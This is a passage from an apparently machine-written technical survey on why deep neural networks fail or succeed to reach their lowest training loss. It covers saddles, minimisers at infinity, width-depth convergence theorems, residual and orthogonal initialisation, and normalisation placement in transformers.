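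With three or more layers, the fall comes from how the network leaves the saddle. If one direction of the target is stronger than all the others, the first escape has rank one in the limit of small weights, so the outputs for all inputs are multiples of a single vector. The network can then assign inputs to at most two classes, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent. The network learns the other directions later.

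Gusev and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in linear networks with two and three layers on MNIST, but not when they trained a single layer directly. It also appeared in ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 when the initial weights were small enough. A network can therefore change substantially while its loss curve is flat near a saddle.

After leaving the saddle at zero, training can head straight to another saddle. *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (Long, 2026) studies a two-layer network with a quadratic activation and fixed output weights. From very small initial weights, gradient flow passes arbitrarily close to a rank-one stationary point. Muon, an optimiser that boosts the weaker directions of a matrix-shaped gradient, can bypass it. The proof needs extra conditions on the task and an initialisation in which one neuron is much larger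 than the rest. The result is about the choice of optimiser rather than the effect of depth.

### Minimisers at infinity

All the failures so far leave the parameters at or near a finite point, but an architecture without a minimiser can approach its infimum only as the parameters diverge. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, show this for networks with one input, one hidden layer and the activation x^d, trained to compute a straight line with nonzero slope. The infimum of the true loss is zero at every width, but the network attains it only if the width is at least d. In a narrower network, any sequence of parameters whose loss goes to zero must diverge to infinity.

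The cubic activation makes this concrete. To compute x with one neuron, take a large number B and use

(x + B)³/(3B²) − B/3 = x + x²/B + x³/(3B²).

The unwanted terms shrink as B grows but never reach zero. Three neurons can cancel them exactly, since (x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

A network with one cubic neuron can approach the infimum of the loss only if its parameters diverge. Suppose the target is x on the interval from −1 to 1, write the neuron as v(wx + b)³, and let q = b/w. If the outgoing weight and the output bias always take their best values for the current q, the loss, measured as the integral of the squared error, has a local minimum at q = 0, where the network computes 1.4x³ and the loss is 8/75, or about 0.107. The loss rises to about 0.187 at q = ±0.378 and then falls towards zero as q goes to infinity in either direction. When all the parameters can vary, the point at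 q = 0 is still a local minimum and the points at q = ±0.378 are saddles, in agreement with the complete classification that Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova give for the cubic activation. Training that converges to the local minimum therefore misses the infimum by about 0.107.

Extra width does not remove the local minimum. At every width, the network has settings that compute the same 1.4x³, in which all neurons share the same q and contribute to the output. Such a setting is a local minimum if exactly one neuron slopes the same way as the target, and a saddle if two or more do. If ten neurons had random, independent directions, exactly one would match the target about 1 per cent of the time, though training can change the directions.

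Whether any choice of parameters attains the infimum depends on the activation. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova cite results that the loss in general has no minimiser for networks with sigmoid, tanh and several other smooth activations, even when the target is smooth. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, a minimiser exists if the target's rate of change is bounded.

Diverging parameters may be common. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) concludes from numerical simulations and proofs in special cases that gradient flow diverges to infinity in most cases of deep network training. The divergence is slow because gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. In time t, the parameters can therefore move a distance of at most √(tD), where D is the total drop in the loss. If the loss starts at 3.5 and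 cannot be negative, they move less than 1,900 units in a million units of time. A finite run may therefore appear to have converged while the weights are still growing.

Their main theorem shows that even when the parameter vector θ(t) diverges, its direction θ(t)/|θ(t)| converges as t goes to infinity, because the path's projection onto the unit sphere has finite length. For neural networks, the theorem requires the activation and the loss to be continuously differentiable and definable, a technical condition that excludes functions that oscillate endlessly, such as the sine on the whole line. The sigmoid and tanh meet these requirements, but the ReLU does not because it is not differentiable at zero.

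Convergence in direction does not imply that the loss approaches its infimum. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter function, the smaller of 1 + eᵗ and (1 − t)². Its minimum is 0, at t = 1. From any start below about −0.32, gradient descent with small steps moves t towards minus infinity. The direction of t is constant throughout, but the value falls only towards 1, so the gap to the minimum approaches 1. The function still has no bad basins, because its value keeps falling as t goes to minus infinity.

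A penalty on the size of the parameters stops them from diverging, because the penalised loss goes to infinity as the parameters do and so has a minimiser. But if the original loss approaches its infimum only as the parameters diverge, its value at that minimiser is above the infimum.

An extra layer can turn an attained infimum into an unattained one. A network with no hidden layer can compute a straight line exactly, but one with a hidden layer of one or two cubic neurons can only approach it. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen note that all the proofs that a minimiser exists concern networks with one hidden layer, and that the question is open for deeper ones. Their theorem does not depend on the answer, because it compares the training loss with the infimum, whether or not any parameter setting attains it.

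## Conditions under which gradient descent provably reaches the best loss

Gradient descent provably reaches the infimum of the loss in arbitrarily deep networks if their width grows fast enough with their depth. In some networks, suitable starting weights or skip connections can replace the extra width. These results are compatible with the negative theorems because they concern different sequences of architectures or different starting weights. Most of the proofs rely on a single matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue limits how slowly the errors can shrink.

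### The kernel matrix

Suppose there are M training examples. Let uᵢ be the network's output for example i and rᵢ its error, the output minus the target. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a gradient step with a small step size h changes the vector of errors approximately as follows:

r → (I − hG)r, where Gᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ · ∇uⱼ.

The matrix G is called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of two outputs with respect to all the parameters, so it measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other. An eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ is a pattern of errors that each step multiplies by 1 − hμ. If every eigenvalue stays above some λ > 0 throughout training and the step size h is small enough, the errors shrink at least as fast as (1 − hλ)^t over t steps, and the loss goes to zero.

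In a dead network, all the outputs have the same gradient, so all the entries of G are equal and all but one of its eigenvalues are zero. The non-zero eigenvalue corresponds to an equal error on every example, so training can remove only the average error, which leaves the lowest loss that a constant output can achieve. Vanishing gradients instead make all the eigenvalues tiny. Hidden layers that give nearly the same values for every input make all the other eigenvalues tiny relative to the largest.

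A convergence proof has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of G is positive at the start and stays positive as the weights change. Wide layers help with both. For example, in the network (v₁w₁ + ⋯ + vₙwₙ)x/√n with standard normal initial weights and the single training input x = 1, G is the average of vᵢ² + wᵢ², which starts close to 2 if n is large. To change the output by 1, gradient descent has to move a typical weight by only about 1/(2√n), or 0.005 at a width of 10,000, so G stays close to 2.

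The proofs for deep networks use a more careful version of the same argument. As long as the errors shrink geometrically, the steps do too, so the weights move only a limited distance. The proofs assume the network is wide enough that G cannot change much over that distance, which keeps the errors shrinking.

### Width that grows with depth

*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* applies this argument to deep linear networks with independent normal initial weights. Up to logarithmic factors, its theorem requires every hidden layer to have a width of at least

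C · L · r · κ³ · d · (1 + ‖Φ‖²).

Here C is a constant, r is the rank of the input data, d is the number of outputs, and ‖Φ‖ is the largest factor by which the best linear map Φ stretches a vector. The number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, where the columns of X are the inputs. With high probability, gradient descent then brings the loss within ε of its infimum in a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε). This is the same rate as for a linear network with one layer, so adding layers does not increase the number of steps. The theorem holds for any data, including targets that no linear map fits exactly.

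The required width includes a factor of L because products of random matrices can shrink a signal. In a linear network, G is a sum of L terms, one per layer, each built from the product of the matrices before that layer and the product of those after it. These products become exponentially small unless the width grows with the depth, as in the lower bound for normal initialization.

Two papers from November 2018 proved similar results for networks with activation functions. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) study ReLU networks with He initialisation. They scale all inputs to length 1 and assume that any two are at least δ apart. If the width exceeds a certain polynomial in M, L and 1/δ, gradient descent brings the squared error below any ε in a number of steps polynomial in M, L and 1/δ and proportional to log(1/ε). Stochastic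 gradient descent also succeeds. The main proof covers training only the hidden layers, but the result extends to training all layers.

The theorem's failure probability is at most exp(−c·(log n)²) for some positive constant c, so it goes to zero as the width grows. Training therefore succeeds with probability tending to one as networks get deeper, provided their widths grow as fast as the polynomial requires. At such widths, dead layers are practically impossible and the signal size is stable.

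*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers smooth activations such as the softplus, log(1 + eˣ), but not the ReLU. For plain networks, its theorem requires a width of about M⁴·2^(cL) for some constant c, and the number of steps also grows exponentially with depth. For residual networks, the required width is only about M⁴L², and the number of steps, about M² log(1/ε), does not depend on depth. These figures omit a factor that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the data.

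Du and colleagues conclude from this comparison that residual connections improve the dependence on depth exponentially. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that there is no such improvement for the ReLU, since their bounds are polynomial with and without residual connections. They also point out that the eigenvalue Du and colleagues leave in their bounds depends on both M and L and might be very small.

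These widths are sufficient, but neither paper proves that they are necessary. Infinite-width theory does, however, give a reason to expect trouble in a plain softplus network. With the scaling that Du and colleagues use, χ₁ is about 0.32, far inside the ordered phase. Ten layers then shrink the squared distance between two similar inputs by a factor of roughly 90,000, and the smallest eigenvalue of G falls at a similar rate. A ReLU network with He initialisation has χ₁ = 1, so its inputs become alike only polynomially with depth. The difference between the two papers' results is therefore at least partly due to their activation functions.

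### Enormous widths and weights that barely move

The polynomial widths these theorems require are far too large for any real network. In *Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem for ReLU classifiers that requires a width of about M¹⁴L¹⁶/φ⁴, where M is the number of examples, L is the number of hidden layers, and φ is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. By their calculation, the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires M²⁴L¹²/φ⁸, where φ is the smallest distance between any two inputs. With 1,000 examples, ten hidden layers and φ = 1, these widths are about 10⁵⁸ and 10⁸⁴ neurons per layer. The residual theorem of Du and colleagues would require about 10¹⁴, ignoring the eigenvalue factor.

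Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials may not apply to practical networks. They attribute most of the polynomials' size to a worst-case treatment of the corner of the ReLU, where its slope jumps. Later proofs require fewer neurons. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) surveys such theorems and includes one for deep networks that requires about M² neurons in a single wide layer for M training examples, which is still a million neurons for 1,000 examples.

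The theorem of Zou and colleagues also doesn't guarantee convergence to the infimum. They use the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the output multiplied by the correct label of 1 or −1. This loss approaches its infimum of zero only as the outputs diverge. To guarantee a loss below ε, the theorem requires a width that grows like 1/ε. For any fixed width, it therefore guarantees only that the loss falls below some small positive value, which is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly.

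Another objection is that these proofs keep the weights near their random starting values. Zou and colleagues, for instance, confine each weight matrix to a small ball around its start. Inside this ball, the gradient can be zero only if the loss on every example is zero, so there are no bad local minima or saddle points. But a network with nearly constant G behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed at random before training. This is called lazy training. Tsipory and colleagues note that such a network does not learn new features of its inputs, which limits what it can express and may make it generalise worse.

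Optimisation succeeds in lazy training, since the training loss still goes to zero. But networks in use have far fewer neurons than the lazy-training theorems assume and change their features considerably during training, so the theorems cannot explain why these networks train well. The theorems also place almost no restriction on the targets, and guarantee that a wide enough network will fit even random labels, so they give no information about the true risk.

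### Orthogonal starts

For deep linear networks, orthogonal initialisation removes the need for width to grow with depth. Hu and colleagues prove that gradient descent from such a start converges to the infimum if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input and have width at least

C · r̃ · κ² · [d(1 + ‖Φ‖²) + log(r/δ)],

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The other symbols are the same as in the theorem for normal weights, except for r̃, the stable rank of the data, which is at most r. The depth does not appear. If r = 10, κ = 10 and d = 1, the theorem for normal weights requires a width of at least 10,000 times L, while this one requires at most about 1,000 times (1 + ‖Φ‖²) plus a logarithmic term, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. The number of steps is again proportional to κ log(1/ε).

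A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so if each layer preserves the length of every vector up to a fixed scale factor, any stretch of consecutive layers does too. Every term in G therefore starts at a reasonable size. A product of independent Gaussian matrices does not generally preserve lengths in this way.

The proof then has to show that the products stay close to length-preserving while the weights change. G is a sum over L layers, so each layer needs to contribute only about 1/L of the change in the output. If each layer changes lengths by a fraction of at most c/L, the whole product changes them by a factor of at most about e^c at any depth, and the width keeps c small.

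A minimum width is still necessary, because at width 1 half of all orthogonal initializations give the product of the weights the wrong sign, and gradient descent may never correct it.

The theorem also doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, because a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero whatever the weights are. In Kogler and colleagues' leaky ReLU networks, orthogonal weights slowed the decay of the signal but did not stop it. Hu and colleagues suggest their result explains why orthogonal weights speed up the training of some nonlinear networks. The known conditions for an infinitely wide network to preserve lengths require orthogonal weights and a nearly linear network. A tanh network can meet them if its values stay close to zero.

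### Residual connections

Residual connections keep products of Jacobians under control in a similar way. Suppose each block adds a correction to its input and the correction has a factor of c/L in front, as in the residual theorem of Du and colleagues. The Jacobian of the block is then I + (c/L)B, where B is the Jacobian of the correction without that factor. If B never stretches a vector by more than b, the product of L such Jacobians changes the length of any vector by a factor between

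(1 − cb/L)^L and (1 + cb/L)^L.

As L grows, these bounds approach e^(−cb) and e^(cb). For cb = 0.5, they are about 0.61 and 1.65 at both 100 layers and a million. The gradient therefore can neither vanish nor explode. The same bounds apply to the distance between inputs, so distinct inputs stay distinct.

Without the factor of 1/L, the corrections could, for example, change a vector's length by up to half at every block. The limits for 100 blocks would then be 0.5¹⁰⁰ and 1.5¹⁰⁰ times the starting length, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and 4 × 10¹⁷. These are worst cases, in which every correction pushes in the same direction. If the corrections start with independent random signs, a correction of relative size s multiplies the mean squared length by 1 + s², so s = 1/√L is small enough to keep the mean squared length below e times its starting value. Du and colleagues note that practitioners achieve a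 similar effect by initialising the residual branches with small weights.

Good Jacobians at the start do not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the best loss in a practical number of steps. Shamir's networks with all weights near 1 are residual networks of width 1, and their initial gradients have ordinary sizes, but gradient descent still takes exponentially many steps to reach a target of −1. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by making the network so wide that the weights can reach the best loss without leaving the region where the Jacobians are good.

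The same problem can be solved without extra width. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, set the output layer of a deep linear network to zero and every other layer to the identity. They call this the zero-asymmetric initialisation. With the loss ½‖W_L⋯W₁ − Φ‖², it reaches a loss below ε for any target matrix Φ in a number of steps proportional to

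L³ log(1/ε).

The hidden layers need only be as wide as the input.

A network with one weight per layer and target −1 illustrates why this works. The hidden weights all start at 1 and stay equal to some value a, while the output weight b starts at 0. With very small steps, a² − b² keeps its initial value of 1, so a never falls below 1. The derivative for b is the error multiplied by a^(L−1), so it is never smaller than the error. Training therefore steadily decreases b, and no hidden weight has to pass through zero.

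The proof for matrices follows the same steps. With W for the product of the first L − 1 matrices, it shows that

WWᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^(L−1).

The right-hand side has no eigenvalue below 1, so W cannot shrink any vector. In continuous time t, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2t) at every depth. The factor of L³ comes from the small step size that the discrete version of the proof needs.

For 50 layers of width 1 and a target of −1, the theorem allows a step size of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and guarantees a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ within about 1.4 billion steps. In experiments with tuned step sizes, the number of steps grew much more slowly than L³, roughly in proportion to √L when the target was minus the identity and to L when the target was a random matrix.

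Wu and colleagues also show that the result still holds after small random changes to the starting weights, whereas the failures of Bartlett and colleagues' identity start depend on exact symmetry. No matching theorem exists for nonlinear residual networks, but in experiments a version of the method did better than standard initialisations. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem for nonlinear networks with particular long-distance skip connections. It requires a width of only one more than the input dimension, provided that the depth exceeds a polynomial in M, so depth plays the role that width plays in the other theorems.

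### Adding noise

Tsipory and colleagues prove a positive result for training with noise added directly to the weights. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with random noise of equal strength in every direction. They also add weight decay. The noise has a temperature of 1/β, so a larger β means less noise. For a network of constant depth with standard scaling, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor of about

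β·exp(−cn/(βM log M)) + M²/β,

where c is a positive constant. To bring the floor below g, β must be at least about M²/g and the width at least about M³/g, up to constants and logarithms. For 1,000 examples and a floor of 0.1, this means around ten billion neurons per layer.

This proof does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. The weight decay matches the distribution of the initial weights, so in equilibrium the weights follow that distribution reweighted by exp(−β·loss). As in the second law of thermodynamics, the distribution of the weights can only get closer to equilibrium, which limits how far it can get from the initial distribution. In a wide network, a nearly zero eigenvalue of G is exponentially unlikely at the start, so it remains unlikely throughout training. In experiments with one hidden layer, the gradients of the outputs changed direction substantially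 during training, which is evidence against lazy training.

At any positive temperature, the floor is above zero, so training with this noise does not reach an infimum of zero. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that switching the noise off at a suitable time and continuing with gradient flow brings the loss to zero with high probability. They expect the same for deeper networks but have not proved it.

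The theorem's constants may depend on depth in any way, so it does not determine how quickly width must increase with the number of layers. It also requires smooth activations, with a bounded one in the last hidden layer, so it does not establish whether noise lets networks with dead layers recover.

Older theorems about Langevin dynamics apply at any depth and width. According to Tsipory and colleagues, however, the floor in these theorems is proportional to the number of parameters divided by β, and the only general estimates of the training time grow exponentially with β. A network with a million parameters would need β well above a million to make the floor small, and the estimated training time would then be so long that the guarantee is useless in practice.

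### Theorems that hold at any depth but stop short of the infimum

Several recent theorems cover very deep networks without requiring extreme widths, but they guarantee something weaker than the lowest loss. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, allow any depth, width, start and dataset. The activations must be smooth, like the sigmoid, tanh or GELU, and the step size must shrink in a prescribed way as the weights grow. The loss then falls at every step, and the smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is at most of order

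T^(−1/L).

For a ten-layer network, reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many steps. The constant in front also grows exponentially with depth.

A small gradient does not imply a small loss. In the earlier chain of 50 normal weights, the squared gradient is typically below 10⁻²⁰ before training begins, even though the loss is near 1 and its infimum is 0. So the theorem is consistent with every slow network described above.

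Mu and Klabjan tested the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 with networks whose layers share their weights, so adding layers does not add parameters. Deeper networks converged more slowly, except that the two-layer network levelled off at the highest loss. They take this as evidence that the slowdown occurs in the general class of models in their theorem. Whether ordinary networks must also slow down this way is an open question.

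*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves a similar result for Adam, momentum and nine other optimisers. If the activation is analytic, as softplus and GELU are, and the parameters stay bounded, then the parameters converge to a point with zero gradient, which may be a saddle point or a bad local minimum. The step sizes must shrink like t^(−ν), with ν above 3/4 and at most 1. With ν = 0.8, halving the guaranteed bound on the remaining error in the loss takes 32 times as many steps.

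*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) comes closer to guaranteeing the infimum. It requires one layer near the output to be wider than the number of examples times the input dimension, but the other layers can be narrow. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each with 784 pixels, that layer would need more than 47 million neurons. Training then gets close to a point with zero gradient, and the weights don't have to stay near their initial values. Such points are global minimisers unless they belong to an exceptional set. The theorem doesn't rule out training ending up near that set, so it doesn't guarantee the lowest loss.

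Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses*, prove that the true risk of deep ReLU networks of any fixed depth goes to zero as the number of gradient descent steps, the number of random restarts and the width go to infinity and the step size goes to zero. The proof assumes that the target function and the input density are piecewise polynomial, and that the risk has a sufficiently regular global minimum. Jentzen and Riekert verify the last assumption only for networks with one hidden layer and one input. Unlike the positive theorem of Cheridito and colleagues, this one uses gradient descent to approach the minimum, but it still needs unlimited restarts so that at least one run starts close enough.

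### Depth against width

For plain ReLU networks, there is a wide gap between the positive and negative theorems. The theorem of Do and colleagues covers growing widths only if they stay far below √(log L), which is about 2.6 at 1,000 layers. The positive theorems require widths such as L¹², which is 10³⁶ at that depth, before accounting for the number of examples. Every practical network lies in between, where neither kind of theorem applies. The gap is nearly closed for deep linear networks with normal weights, where gradient descent needs a width almost proportional to depth and a multiple of the depth is enough.

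In the table, M is the number of training examples, and the widths leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the data.

| Depth against width | Architecture | Start | Proved outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth grows at fixed width, or faster than exp(c·n²) for every c | Plain ReLU | Independent random weights and biases | Loss stays above its infimum with probability tending to one | Do and colleagues |
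| Depth grows at width 1 | Linear | Normal, or all weights near 1 | Number of steps grows exponentially with L | Shamir |
| Width at most L^(1−γ) | Linear | Normal | Number of steps grows exponentially with L^γ, with probability at least 0.9 | Hu and colleagues |
| Width at least a multiple of L | Linear | Normal | Reaches the infimum in a number of steps independent of L | Du and Hu |
| Any depth, width above a bound set by the data | Linear | Orthogonal | Reaches the infimum in a number of steps independent of L | Hu and colleagues |
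| Any depth, width at least the input dimension | Linear residual | Zero-asymmetric | Reaches the infimum in about L³ log(1/ε) steps | Wu and colleagues |
| Width at least a polynomial in L and M | ReLU, plain or residual | He | Loss goes to zero with probability tending to one | Allen-Zhu and colleagues |
| Width at least M⁴ times an exponential in L | Plain, smooth activation | Normal | Loss goes to zero | Du and colleagues |
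| Width at least M⁴L² | Residual, smooth activation, corrections scaled by 1/L | Normal | Loss goes to zero | Du and colleagues |
| Fixed depth, width at least M³ | Plain, smooth activation, noise in training | Normal | Expected loss falls to a positive floor | Tsipory and colleagues |
| Fixed depth, width and restarts go to infinity | Plain ReLU | Many random starts | Risk goes to zero if a regular minimiser exists | Jentzen and Riekert |
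| Any depth and width | Plain, smooth activation | Any | Gradient becomes small, but the loss may stay high | Mu and Klabjan |

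## Whether these failures occur in the deep networks that people train

Very deep networks in practical use sometimes finish training at a higher loss than they could reach, but dead layers are almost never the cause. The classic example is a set of image classifiers from 2015 in which the deeper networks performed worse. Today's language models have skip connections and normalisation layers, which prevent the worst failures, but many still make poor use of their later layers.

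### Plain and residual image classifiers

He and colleagues trained convolutional networks, in which each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. They compared plain networks with residual ones that had the same layers plus skip connections, which added no parameters. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

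| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The skip connections only made training faster at 18 layers, but at 34 layers they cut the error by 3.5 percentage points. The 34-layer residual network also had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, whereas the 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer plain network.

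On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60 per cent. The residual networks improved with depth, from a test error of 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to 6.43 per cent at 110. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1 per cent, but its test error was 7.93 per cent, worse than at 110 layers. He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images.

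### Why the deeper plain networks did worse

Kaiming He and colleagues found that gradients in these networks had a healthy size, so they suspected exponentially slow convergence rather than vanishing gradients. The networks used batch normalisation, which keeps the forward signal from vanishing and makes dead layers unlikely. Training for three times as many iterations did not remove the problem, which rules out a mild delay but not exponentially slow convergence.

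A gradient of ordinary size can still be of little use for training. Suppose a Jacobian stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and sends 99 others to zero. Its mean squared stretch is 1, so the average size of the gradient looks normal, but training can make progress in only one direction out of 100.

A milder version of this can make training very slow. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a 4,000-layer convolutional network on MNIST from either normally distributed or orthogonal initial weights. Both had the same variance, chosen so that gradients keep their average size. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was still below 60 per cent after 90,000 steps. With orthogonal weights, which keep the stretch similar in all directions, test accuracy passed 60 per cent within one epoch and reached 95 per cent after 10,000 steps.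 The slow network behaved much as He and colleagues conjectured, and the size of its gradients would not have revealed the problem.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares simplified plain and residual networks trained for equally long. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in the plain networks and by 1.51 in the residual ones. Each of these residual networks is equivalent to a plain network with particular weights, so the plain architecture could represent the residual network's better solution. The step size may account for part of the difference, because the 44-layer plain network trained only with steps a tenth as large as the others used.

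Neither experiment used the batch-normalised ReLU networks of 2015, so an uneven Jacobian is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for those networks' higher training error.

### Ten thousand layers without skip connections

Xiao and colleagues also trained plain convolutional networks with 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation. The networks had 128 channels per layer (the convolutional counterpart of width) and tanh activations. All four networks learned in about the same number of epochs. The 10,000-layer network reached a test accuracy of 99 per cent on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10.

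The initialisation made this possible. A convolution normally combines each position with its neighbours, so with ordinary random weights the differences between nearby positions fade over many layers. Xiao and colleagues set all the initial weights to zero except those at the centre of each 3-by-3 filter, which they made an orthogonal matrix. At the start of training, each layer therefore processed every position separately and preserved the length of the vector at that position, except for a small change caused by the curvature of tanh.

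When orthogonal weights were spread over the whole patch instead, networks up to several thousand layers deep still reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers, but this was a failure of generalisation, since training had fitted every example.

The extra depth did not improve accuracy. The 10,000-layer plain network classified 82 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent for the 110-layer residual network of He and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Xiao and colleagues shrank the images early in the plain network to save computation. Without the shrinking, a 50-layer plain network reached 89.9 per cent, about as good as the best tanh network they knew of. They concluded that the test performance of plain convolutional networks levels off after tens or hundreds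 of layers, so skip connections probably do more than make training easier.

In shallower networks of 10 to 600 layers, the trainable depth closely followed the depth scale ξ, as Schoenholz and colleagues had found for fully connected networks. Some of these runs lasted 100,000 steps, about seven times as long as the earlier ones.

### Where transformers normalise

Language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector of length n and pass these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream.

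Normalisation layers control the size of this vector. RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Both work on one token at a time, unlike batch normalisation, and neither can restore a signal that is exactly zero. If N is the normalisation and F is one part of a block, the two main arrangements are

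Post-Norm: x → N(x + F(x)),

Pre-Norm: x → x + F(N(x)).

In Post-Norm, the skip connection passes through the normalisation. If x and F(x) are uncorrelated and equally large, their sum is √2 times as large as either, so N divides it by √2. After 24 blocks, with two additions each, the part of the gradient that travels only along skip connections shrinks by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Some of the gradient takes other routes through the blocks, but *Mix-LN* (2024) still reports severe vanishing in the early layers of a Post-Norm language model with 130 million parameters at the start of training. The same model with Pre-Norm had healthy gradients in its early layers and weaker ones in its later layers.

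Post-Norm models can finish training with a very high loss. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models of four sizes and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. With Post-Norm, the 130-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 26.95, but the three larger ones, with up to a billion parameters, ended between 1,368 and 1,410. Two hybrid schemes that also normalise after the addition failed at the two largest sizes, with perplexities close to Post-Norm's.

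These perplexities correspond to a loss of about 7.2, whereas guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2's vocabulary gives 10.4. The failed models had therefore learned something, probably just how common each token is. If so, they were stuck near the lowest loss that a constant prediction can reach, like the dead and stalled networks described earlier, though Sun and colleagues do not check this.

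### Late layers that contribute little

Pre-Norm trains much more reliably, and almost all modern language models use it. But their later layers often do little, a problem that Sun and colleagues call the curse of depth. They removed single layers from trained LLaMA2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Many of the layers after about the 18th made almost no difference to the score. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers changed the residual stream's direction by less than 36 degrees. In BERT-Large, an older Post-Norm model, the early layers were the ones that could be removed with little effect.

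The growth of the residual stream could explain this. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) supposes that every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. After 100 additions, the stream typically has length 10, and another vector of length 1 turns it by only about 6 degrees. Because N divides by the size of the stream, the Jacobian of a late block also gets closer to the identity as the stream grows.

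Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, it kept the variance of the final layer's output to about 25, compared with 175 without it. The method reduced the perplexity of the billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71, and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50.

When Sun and colleagues instead applied the factor 1/√l after the addition, so that it also shrank the skip path, training failed with a perplexity of 1,358. The product of these factors is about 1/22,000 after 12 layers, so the contributions of the early layers fade quickly.

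The improvement from LayerNorm Scaling implies that ordinary Pre-Norm training does not reach the lowest achievable loss. The scaled input goes directly into weight matrices, so a Pre-Norm network without scaling can compute the same function if those weights are smaller by a factor of √l. Some choice of weights would give the 7-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model a loss of 2.50, and training therefore left it at least 0.19 above the lowest loss it can achieve. Both models trained on only 20 billion tokens, so more training might narrow the gap.

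An idle late layer is a much smaller problem than a network that fails to train. With a billion parameters, the loss was 2.75 with LayerNorm Scaling, 2.83 with plain Pre-Norm and 7.24 with Post-Norm. The Post-Norm model is unusable as a language model, while the Pre-Norm model works but wastes some of its computation.

Other studies also find that models do not use all their depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the variance of the last layer grows with depth at a controlled width, and that deeper models make poorer use of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number used, so the added depth is not entirely wasted.

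### Transformers with up to 512 blocks

Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, which makes the effect of depth hard to isolate. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) kept the width at 128 and trained transformers with 48 to 512 blocks on up to 2.6 billion tokens. The table shows how the final validation loss changed with depth when every method used the same step size.

| Method | Effect of adding blocks |
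|---|---|
| Post-Norm | Training diverged from 192 blocks |
| Peri-Norm, which normalises the input and output of each part | Loss rose beyond 96 blocks |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Loss rose beyond 96 blocks |
| Pre-Norm | Loss stopped falling after 256 blocks and was higher at 512 |
| DeepNet, which enlarges the skip path before normalising | Loss fell at every depth, but stayed well above LayerRoPE's |
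| LayerRoPE | Loss fell almost steadily and was the lowest |

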